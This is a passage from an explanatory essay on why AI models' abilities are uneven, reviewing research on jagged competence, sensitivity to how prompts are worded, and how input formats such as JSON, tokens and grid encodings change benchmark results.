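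Toner's second explanation is that only some jobs come with all the necessary information in text. A programmer can give a model the entire code base. But a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants at a university has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date and know whom to call for an exception. A model could be able to do each of these steps and still fail, because nobody has written down what it needs to know. Toner adds that models do worse where someone is trying to trick them, and where the work depends on handling physical things.

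Uneven training data is another likely cause. A model sees some subjects and puzzles thousands of times in training and others hardly at all. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen many of the earlier problems or their answers. *Humanity's First Exam* found a more recent sign of this in about 8% of wrong answers, where the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a detail that the researchers had changed.

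Uneven data would matter less if models generalised as well as people do. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he calls a very fundamental problem. People who are good at one task are often good at similar tasks, because what they learn usually applies to those too. A model may have learned a method that works only for the examples it was trained on.

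*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows how uneven ability can arise in very small networks. Each network saw boards with pieces of different weights in five slots and had to predict what type of board would come next. The correct prediction depended only on the total weight in the first slot and what had happened on earlier boards. After training, Tsiokos could recover the first slot's total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned well only the part of the game that their training rewarded. Their predictions were almost perfect on average, yet for some specially built sequences their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models behave the same way.

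These causes can operate together, and outsiders cannot easily separate them because companies disclose little about their training data. Checkable rewards explain models' strength in mathematics and programming better than they explain miscounted mugs. The number of mugs can be checked too, so that weakness more likely comes from how models process images. More reasoning hardly helps with it. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for answering correctly on all 16 tries fell by 42.4 points on mathematical questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

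### Why users meet the gaps so often

A model with a good average score can still fail its users more often than that score suggests. The economist Joshua Gans offers a mathematical reason in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Gans imagines all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between.

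The correct answer wanders up and down along the line at random, so the further a task is from a known point, the less that point helps. Suppose two neighbouring known points are a distance X apart, and a task lies at distance d from the left one. The AI's best estimate lies on the straight line joining the two known answers, and its expected squared error is

d(X − d) ÷ X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and peaks at X/4 in the middle. It averages X/6 across the gap, so a gap twice as long has twice the average error.

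Long gaps also contain more tasks because they take up more of the line, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the walker's average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If spans averaging more than 6 metres are unsafe, the bridge is safe by the engineer's average but not by the walker's.

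In the full model, the known points fall at random with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ. To find the average gap around a random task, each gap has to count in proportion to its length, which gives the average of X² divided by the average of X:

(2/λ²) ÷ (1/λ) = 2/λ

Users therefore experience gaps that are, on average, twice as long as the average gap. The average error in a gap of length X is X/6, so users' average error is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap.

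The bridge analogy also explains how two users can disagree about one model. A user who knows where the supports are can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, and so can benefit from a bridge that a stranger would be right not to cross. Gans calls the first user calibrated and the stranger blind.

Gans argues that making models larger will not remove the unevenness. With twice as many supports, the bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Random gaps between known points also stay just as uneven relative to their average, because their standard deviation equals that average however many points there are.

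This claim is about unevenness relative to the average, but a user with a fixed tolerance for error does much better as models grow. In Gans's model, the share of tasks that fall in gaps longer than L is (1 + λL)e^(−λL). If a user can tolerate gaps up to twice the average, 41% of tasks fall in gaps that are too long. If the number of known points doubles and the user's tolerance stays the same, the share drops to 9%. Surprising failures should therefore become much rarer with scale, unless people give better models harder work or expect more of them.

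How far the argument applies to real models depends on several assumptions:

- **Tasks lie along one line.** Real tasks differ in many ways at once. Gans shows that large gaps also catch more tasks in higher dimensions, although the formula for the error changes.
- **Users' tasks are spread evenly.** This matters most. People probably ask mainly about common subjects, which also have the most training data. If the walker spent equal time on short and long spans, the experienced average would fall back to 5 metres, and if most of that time went on short spans it would be lower still. A specialist with unusual questions could fare worse than Gans predicts.
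- **More knowledge never hurts.** In Gans's model, extra known points cannot increase the expected error on any task. Real updates can make a model worse at some tasks, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4.
- **Similar tasks fail together.** Two tasks in the middle of the same gap should both be risky. Among the 12 best models on Humanity's First Exam, however, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one problem question, and the model got the other three right every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

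The last result suggests that real gaps in ability can be very narrow, or that questions that look similar to a person are very different for an AI model. Either way, a user who tests an AI model on a few similar tasks learns less about the next one than Gans's model implies. Gans's model shows convincingly that an average score can overstate the reliability people experience, but it can't be used to estimate by how much for any real product.

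### Whether people are uneven too

People are also better at some tasks than others, so "jagged" could arguably describe them just as well. Morris and colleagues use groups of people as their baseline because individuals are uneven. They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's.

Many people would still score fairly high on their index. Suppose people's results on the two tests in the Gemini example were normally distributed and unrelated. About 20% of people would then have an index of at least 0.91, Gemini 3 Pro's value, and about 3% would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50. Human abilities are usually somewhat correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5 these shares would drop to about 7% and 0.3%. On these two tasks, then, the older model was more uneven than almost any person, but the newer one was within the human range.

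People are also less reliable than complaints about AI imply. When one candidate question for Humanity's First Exam asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Even on the final questions, people scored 90.8%, below the 96% to 98% that the five best models scored on one try. If people's mistakes were independent, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. But Kelly and colleagues didn't test people this way, and people may learn from one version of a question to the next, so the real figure could be much higher.

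Different tasks are hard for models and for people. That finding survives the objection, which is right that uneven ability is not unusual in itself and that a single silly mistake proves little about a model. A client who hires an accountant knows from a lifetime's experience what to expect of accountants, including that they can count. Judging a model by that experience misleads the client, which is why the model's failures are so much more surprising than the accountant's.

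### Whether the profile is smoothing out

Models are improving quickly in some of their weakest areas. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the score for answering correctly on all 16 tries rose from 49.7% to 73.7% on Humanity's First Exam, and from 30.5% to 62.4% on its visual questions. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. OpenAI estimates, according to EconoTimes, that its agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

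These figures show that models have improved at tasks they were bad at, but their abilities may not have become more even, because they have also improved at tasks they were good at. Most tests can't measure that second improvement, since a model that already scores 98% in mathematics can barely raise its score, even if it can now solve much harder problems. The jaggedness index can miss it too, because it clips z-scores. If a model's z-scores on two tasks rose from 3 and 0 to 10 and 1, the gap between them would triple, but its index would fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

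Researchers disagree about the long run. Toner expects AI to keep improving and to keep failing in important ways, because tasks differ in whether they can be checked, written down or done remotely, and those differences will not disappear soon. Toner also stresses that AI could still eventually surpass people at most things, and that the order in which abilities arrive matters a great deal in the meantime. Morris and colleagues also expect abilities to remain uneven, but accept that this may be a passing stage and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

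There is already good evidence that models' ability is becoming more even on elementary questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 88.9% and 98.3% in all four broad areas of Humanity's First Exam on the strict 16-try measure, the narrowest range of any model tested. But Mowshowitz criticised the same model for its extreme difficulty in working out what users want. Only 12 of the exam's 544 questions test whether a model grasps an implied meaning, so a model can do very well on the exam and still have that weakness.

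## How the wording of a request changes the result

On Humanity's First Exam, a small change of detail could make a model fail a question that it otherwise solved. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can sometimes change a model's results too, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. As a result, two people can report opposite things about the same model and task. Early studies made prompt sensitivity look like a severe flaw. Later work suggests that wording has little effect on average scores but still changes a noticeable share of individual answers.

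### Wording, chance and missing information

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt sensitivity as equivalent prompts producing different distributions of answers. It is therefore a difference between success rates, which two anecdotes, each based on a single attempt, can hardly reveal. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with one wording and 40% with another. If two people try a different wording each, once, their results will differ 56% of the time. If both wordings had a 60% success rate, chance alone would make their results differ 48% of the time.

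Measuring the effect of wording takes repeated runs of each prompt. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variation in outputs to differences within a single model, so anyone comparing one sample per prompt can mistake noise for an effect of wording. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), improving the prompt corrected systematic errors but did not make repeated runs more alike.

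Leaving needed information out of a request is a different problem from how the request is worded. "Plan a week of dinners for someone with a nut allergy" is a different request from "Plan a week of dinners", and it gets a more suitable plan because it mentions the allergy. Much popular advice about prompting is advice to supply more information.

It is not always clear whether a rewording keeps the meaning of a request. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "My dog is sick" and "My chihuahua is sick". These are interchangeable in many conversations, but if the next question is how much medicine to give, the breed matters. Anyone studying prompt sensitivity has to decide which rewordings keep the meaning, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

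### The early evidence

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter. For each of 25 of these tasks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 200 versions of the instructions. They then checked the versions by hand and discarded 10% on one benchmark and 16% on another.

Tiny edits had large and inconsistent effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Wording also changed the models' rankings. On one task, T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings put the models in mostly opposite orders.

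Those pairs are extreme cases. Two hundred wordings make almost 20,000 pairs, and some will disagree badly even if most do not. But differences between wordings were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks, so the effect was not confined to a few extreme pairs.

The models in this study are now very old, and on many tasks an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

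### How much of it was the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers had measured came from how answers were scored. On multiple-choice tests, scoring software often ignores what the model writes and picks the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability. On other tests, it searches the response for an expected string. Either method can mark a right answer wrong if new instructions lead the model to express it differently.

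Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the answers in the usual way where they could, and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, which anyone can download, using the model as judge also raised the rank correlation between versions from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models finish in the same order.

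On a mathematics benchmark where the software recognised equivalent expressions, scoring by rules worked as well as using a judge, with a correlation of 0.96 for both methods. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also found that scoring a single fixed phrasing of each answer distorts results, including for open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

This objection doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. For each benchmark, human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some versions and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

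Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability. Results are even more stable for an ordinary user, who sees one wording and not twelve. Their agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81, so two randomly chosen wordings disagreed only 19% as often as they would have by chance. Chance disagreement between right and wrong can't exceed 50%, so two users with different wordings would have got different results on at most about 9% of questions. The limit is 16% on GPQA Diamond.

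### Why prompting tips contradict each other

In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School ran every prompt 100 times to separate the effect of wording from chance. They asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, starting each prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

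Across all the questions, politeness made almost no difference, but it could matter a lot on individual ones. One wording beat the other by 61 points on one question and lost by 63 on another, and these gaps are far larger than chance would produce even among 198 comparisons. Two people who each tested both wordings on a different one of these questions could honestly recommend opposite wordings, and neither recommendation would help with the next question.

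The standard for success affected the score more than the politeness of the prompt did. With the usual prompt, GPT-4o beat random guessing by 22 points when it had to answer a question correctly in most of the 100 runs, but by only 5 points when it had to be right every time.

All these runs used temperature 0, a setting that makes the software pick the most probable token each time, but answers to an identical prompt still varied. Many studies of wording run each version once at temperature 0 and attribute every difference in the answers to the wording, so they probably count some noise as prompt sensitivity.

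Prompting tips also go out of date. *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by the same group, tested the advice to tell a model to "think step by step". Models that don't reason before answering improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20–80% longer to answer.

### "The Wording Effect" and its worst case

The most dramatic recent figures come from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which reworded the problems themselves, whereas Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions around them. The paper tested eight fairly small open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics).

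One language model wrote the rewordings, a second discarded any that changed the correct answer, and a third graded the answers. About 20 rewordings per problem passed the check. Some simply rephrased the problem or made it more polite, while others retold it in the voice of a farmer or a detective, or split it into smaller questions. The grading model accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, so rigid scoring is unlikely to explain the results.

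Each model answered every version once. "Reported" accuracy counts only the original wording. "Worst" counts a problem as solved only if the model solved the original and every rewording, and "best" counts it if any version succeeded. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many of a model's originally correct answers failed under at least one rewording. These are some of the results for grade-school mathematics:

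| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |

Across all eight models and three benchmarks, the average gap between worst and best was 74.7 points.

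Phi-4's fall from 93.4% to 38.2% looks like a collapse, but a small failure rate can produce it if there are enough chances to fail. Of the problems that Phi-4 solved in their original wording, 38.2 ÷ 93.4 = 41% survived every rewording. If each of 20 rewordings has the same independent chance p of failing, then

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.41, so p ≈ 4.4%

Phi-4 failed 6.6% of the problems in their original wording. If it had failed each version of a problem independently at that same rate, it would have solved all 21 versions only 0.934²¹ = 24% of the time. Its measured worst-case accuracy is higher than that, so a drop of this size is possible even if rewording does no harm on average.

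Real failures probably cluster on certain problems, which this calculation doesn't account for, so the average failure rate behind the same fall is probably higher than 4.4%. Other results in the paper also suggest a higher rate. Across all models and benchmarks, the mildest change, adding blank space, turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and splitting a problem into smaller questions did so for 48.9%.

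The effect of a single rewording is the most informative result for ordinary users. Answers to about 67% of problems switched between right and wrong under at least one rewording, but one rewording picked at random revealed the switch in only 30% of those problems, or about 20% of all problems. That is still a lot of disagreement for small models, but it is far less than 74.7 points.

### Who checked the rewordings

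Language models did all the checking, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human validated it. This matters a lot for a worst-case score, because one faulty rewording is enough to fail a problem. If about 4–5% of the rewordings had lost a fact or changed the question, that alone could have caused Phi-4's entire drop.

An error rate like that is quite plausible. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar automatic check and then had people review some of the rewordings. On grade-school mathematics, the reviewers disagreed with 7.6% of the check's verdicts. *The Wording Effect* also uses kinds of rewording such as "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which sound risky for a test that is supposed to preserve meaning.

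In one of the paper's examples, the original problem states that the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second. The reworded version asks how much thinner it is, and Phi-4 replies that it doesn't have enough information. The printed example is abridged, so the omitted part may give the number. If it doesn't, Phi-4 was right. Other failures are clearly the model's fault. Qwen3-8B could work out the price of four apples and two oranges when the problem was a short story about John at the local store, but not when a customer bought them at a farmers' market.

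When Thakur and colleagues used different models to write, check and mark the rewordings, the share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The tested models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording were most harmful, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This agreement rules out pure noise, but it would also occur if those rewordings had damaged the problems.

The paper concludes that the strongest models depend most on wording, because they lose many more correct answers than they gain. Much of this imbalance follows from their high starting scores, since a model that starts at 93% can lose up to 93 points but gain no more than 7. In the table, better models mostly lose a smaller share of the answers they originally got right, from 94% for Mistral-7B to 59% for Phi-4.

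### Gentler rewordings

Faghih and colleagues used rewordings closer to how people naturally vary a question, such as reordering clauses or sounding more casual. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, with about eight rewordings per problem, GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.7% of problems in every wording, compared with 38.0% in *The Wording Effect*.

Part of that difference comes from using fewer rewordings. At the failure rate implied by the 38.0%, the model would have dropped to about 65% with eight rewordings. The rest presumably comes from the gentler rewordings, although the difference may be smaller than it looks because the paper's tables give conflicting figures for this measure. For another model, Qwen3-32B, one table gives 86.0% and another gives 67.9%.

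The paper also reports how often two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different marks, which is close to what two users would experience. For GPT-4.1, the results were:

| Benchmark | Original wording correct | Average over wordings | Correct in at least one | Two wordings get different marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 10% |
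| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 96.5% | 8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 3% |

Rewording questions barely changes average accuracy because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In the clearest case, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA whether each question was scored on its original wording or by the most common result across rewordings. Yet the two methods gave different results on 23% of the questions.

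### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce sensitivity to wording on some tasks, which suggests that current frontier models are less sensitive on those tasks. When Faghih and colleagues switched on reasoning for Qwen3-32B, the chance that two wordings would get different marks fell from 13% to 8% on TruthfulQA and from 5% to 1% on MATH-500. On SimpleQA it rose slightly, from 17% to 19%, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

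Humanity's First Exam indirectly tests how sensitive the newest models are to wording. GPT-6.2 Astra lost only about five points when it had to get every version of a question right on every try, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost about fifty. The versions differed in details as well as phrasing, but a model that was very sensitive to wording could hardly have done as well as Astra.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested how wording affects models' choices, though not their abilities. It asked models whether they would attend first to a living being or to an object. A language model reworded 285 of these prompts, and two other models checked the new versions and approved 262. Across four models, the rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in choices. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe creatures from other planets, uses five rewordings written by hand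 and collects ten responses to each from every model. This design would also suit tests of ability.

### What wording explains about conflicting reports

Two people can get different answers to the same factual question or puzzle because they worded it differently, especially if the model can only just solve it. A failure with one wording is therefore good reason to doubt any claim that the model cannot do the task. Of the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in their original form, it answered 45% correctly in at least one rewording, though this helps only users who can recognise the right answer.

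Asking the model to reword the question does not easily solve this problem. Faghih and colleagues tried it on SimpleQA and report better results for six of seven models. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often.

Wording is a poor explanation for lasting disagreements. Rewording usually changes average scores over many questions by five points or less, so if a model works poorly for one person all week but well for another, they are probably using different systems, setting different tasks or supplying different information. Most of the evidence also comes from questions with a single correct answer. Thakur and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings apply to open-ended work, which many of the most striking anecdotes describe. In a long programming job, a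 misleading phrase at the start could lead to hours of misdirected work, or the model could detect and correct the error.

People can also easily give wording too much credit when they reword a failed request and then succeed. If the model succeeds 60% of the time with either wording, repeating the original request would have been just as likely to work. Running the original request a few more times would show whether the wording made the difference.

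## How the format of the input changes the result

Supplying the same material in a different form can change a model's average score by seventy points, whereas rewording a question usually changes it by five or less. The input format is the form in which the task material reaches the model. It includes layout (the line breaks, labels and punctuation around the text) and encoding (how the user represents the material itself). For example, a user might supply a company's accounts as a pasted table, a chart or a scanned page. Sometimes the material doesn't reach the model at all, as when a user pastes a link that the model can't open.

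### Labels, spaces and separators

The best-known figures on prompt layout are now three years old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 53 tasks. They changed only details such as a label's capitalization, the punctuation after it, or the spacing between parts of the prompt. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between its best and worst layouts.

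The median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was only 7.5 points. If the ten accuracies were roughly normally distributed, two people who each picked a layout at random would get results that differ by about 3 points on average. Sclar and colleagues also scored most answers by taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability, a method that Hua and colleagues later showed can exaggerate such effects.

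Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. Many benchmarks show the model a few solved examples before the real question, and these researchers varied only the character between the examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU:

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
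| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from one character, the question mark, which accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, the science test, the gaps for the four open models were between 2 and 10 points.

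Telling the model which character separated the examples often helped a lot. It raised Llama-3.1-70B's average on a common-sense test from 52.2% to 77.8%. Much of the difficulty was therefore probably in recognizing where one example ended and the next began. Few people type a row of solved examples into a chatbot, so this problem affects benchmark scores and automated systems more than most anecdotes.

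### The required form of the answer

Results can also depend on the answer format a question requires. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They made three versions of each question in each format, and counted it as solved in that format if the model got at least two of the three right. GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format, but only 12.1% in all four. For the larger GLM4-32B, the figures were 89.9% and 26.0%. Llama-3.1-8B and 70B showed similarly wide gaps.

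The contrast between 76.7% and 12.1% makes GLM4-9B look more erratic than it was. Blind guessing gets about half of true/false questions right, which inflates the higher figure. The lower figure can't exceed the model's score in its worst format, fill-in-the-blank, which was 24.8%. Of the questions it got right in that format, it got nearly half right in every other format too.

The formats also test somewhat different abilities. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model may recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. GLM4-9B scored 47.7% on multiple-choice questions and 26.6% on open ones. Someone who tests it with multiple-choice questions will therefore form a better opinion of it than someone who asks open questions.

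Programs often need answers in JSON, a format with labelled fields. Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that requiring JSON lowers some models' accuracy much more than others'. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% when it could reason freely and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its longer JSON answers ran into a length limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in JSON even when the limit was four times higher.

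Stronger models can also lose accuracy when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME contest, but only 91.0%, or seven fewer, when it answered in JSON. Fan recovered most of Haiku's loss by letting it reason in prose before filling in the fields. A programmer whose software requires JSON from the start may therefore see a much weaker Haiku than a chat user does.

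### Tokens and the letters in a word

Miscounting the letters in a word is one of the best-known elementary mistakes language models make. A model receives text as numbers, one for each token, rather than as letters. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the input doesn't show the three r's. To count them, the model has to have learned each token's spelling, then add up the r's across the tokens. Writing an essay about strawberries depends on the word's meaning rather than its spelling, so a model can do that well and still miscount.

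Putting spaces between the letters of a word usually gives each letter its own token. A model that can run code can instead count the letters exactly with one line of Python.

Chess notation has the same difficulty. A notation called FEN describes a position in one line, with a letter for each piece and a digit for each run of empty squares. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) points out that the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may merge three neighbouring pawns, written PPP, into one token. Some squares then take up more of the model's input than others. But when the researchers tried three board notations on a Qwen2.5 model before training it, the scores were similar, so uneven tokens don't always do measurable harm.

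Chess notations can differ in content as well. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, FEN gives the current position without its history, while a list of moves gives the history but has to be replayed to find the position. Someone who pastes a list of moves and asks for the best next one is therefore asking the model to work out the position and then choose a move. If the model makes a mistake in the replay, it can give sensible advice about the wrong position. The choice of move notation may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) suggests that models saw the ordinary notation of chess books far more often in training than the notation chess programs use.

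Models can struggle to play chess even when they can see the current board. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models could request the board and a list of legal moves, so they didn't have to work out the position from earlier moves. Most of the 44 models still couldn't reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. Among models without reasoning, 72% of games ended because the model failed to produce a valid action within the allowed number of tries, so their results are a poor measure of chess skill.

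### The same puzzles as numbers and as pictures

ARC puzzles show most clearly how much encoding can matter. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. People see the grids as pictures, but in most tests AI models receive them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour.

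Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, in both forms. Either way, the model had to state the rule in words and return the finished grid as numbers. One wrong cell counted as a failure. These are the shares of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, or its rough equivalent:

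| Model | Numbers | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw pictures and drew their answers in an editing tool, got 73.0% right. A user who gave o3 the puzzles as numbers could therefore report that it beats people, while one who gave it screenshots could report that it is hopeless. The first user would have succeeded and the second failed on at least 71% of the puzzles, well above the 50% maximum that chance alone could produce.

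On picture puzzles, the models identified the rule more often than their scores suggest. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Models often misjudged the size of the grid. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) adds that models tend to confuse a cell with its neighbours in a picture of a 20×20 grid. A model can therefore find the right rule and still fail because it copies a cell wrongly.

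But representing colours as numbers made the models look better at abstract reasoning than they were. Digits have an order that the colours were not supposed to have, and a model can use it as a shortcut. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. When o3 had numeric input and Python, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

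Beger and colleagues also replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "&", which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. The experiment doesn't rule out that the symbols also lowered accuracy by splitting into tokens less evenly than digits do.

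### When pictures and tools help

Numeric input is not always better. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of a maze game from ARC-AGI-3, presented in several forms. A person needs about 10 actions to finish the level.

| What the model had | Actions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 64×64 grid of numbers | 200–300 | Failed |
| A picture | 12–24 | Solved |
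| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 | Solved |
| The same, and the ability to run code | 6 | Solved |

This is one trial on one level, so the exact counts mean little. But the reversal makes sense. A ConceptARC answer has to reproduce every cell exactly, which is easier from numbers. A player in a maze mainly needs to see where the walls are, which is hard to work out from 4,096 numbers in a row. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than the models in the ConceptARC study and may read pictures better.

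On a harder level of the same game, Gemini ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 actions when Banwait added an explanation of what each object did. This result is weaker evidence about encoding, because the explanation gave the model information that players are supposed to discover for themselves.

Tools can make up for an awkward encoding, but only if the model uses them well. Access to Python raised o3's score on picture puzzles from 5.6% to 29.2%, because o3 used image-processing software to read the grids. Claude and Gemini gained less than 2 points from it. Later systems do much better. Banwait lists scores above 95% on ARC-AGI-3's public games for harnesses built around GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. So the complaint that models can't handle such grids is out of date for anyone with a good harness, but it may still be accurate for someone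 pasting numbers into a plain chat window.

A harness can also try several encodings. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, had models attempt each puzzle as text, as an image and by writing code, and then had a model choose among up to 29 candidate answers. This system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best single model. Some of that gain surely came from the extra attempts and the judging, so it doesn't measure the value of mixing encodings alone.

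### Material that never reached the model

Some users expect a model to fetch or run things it can't. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) examines 500 conversations about Python programming for signs of this. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 on a free chatbot that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. The chatbot could not open web pages, accept files, run code or remember earlier conversations.

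After setting aside 92 conversations that were mostly not in English or not about Python, the researchers found a likely misconception in 50 of the remaining 408, or about one in eight. The commonest were:

- **Web access (20 conversations).** One user linked to a set of images and asked for a system to detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote a program without knowing how the files were organised.
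- **Finding errors that appear only when a program runs (14).** Users asked the chatbot to remove every error from a program it had no means of running.
- **Calculation (7).** Users asked for the value of an expression, as if the chatbot contained a calculator.
- **Running code (4).** One user told the chatbot to "make the code run and check for input 5".
- **Memory of earlier conversations (4).** One user asked it to redo a problem it had solved in a previous session.

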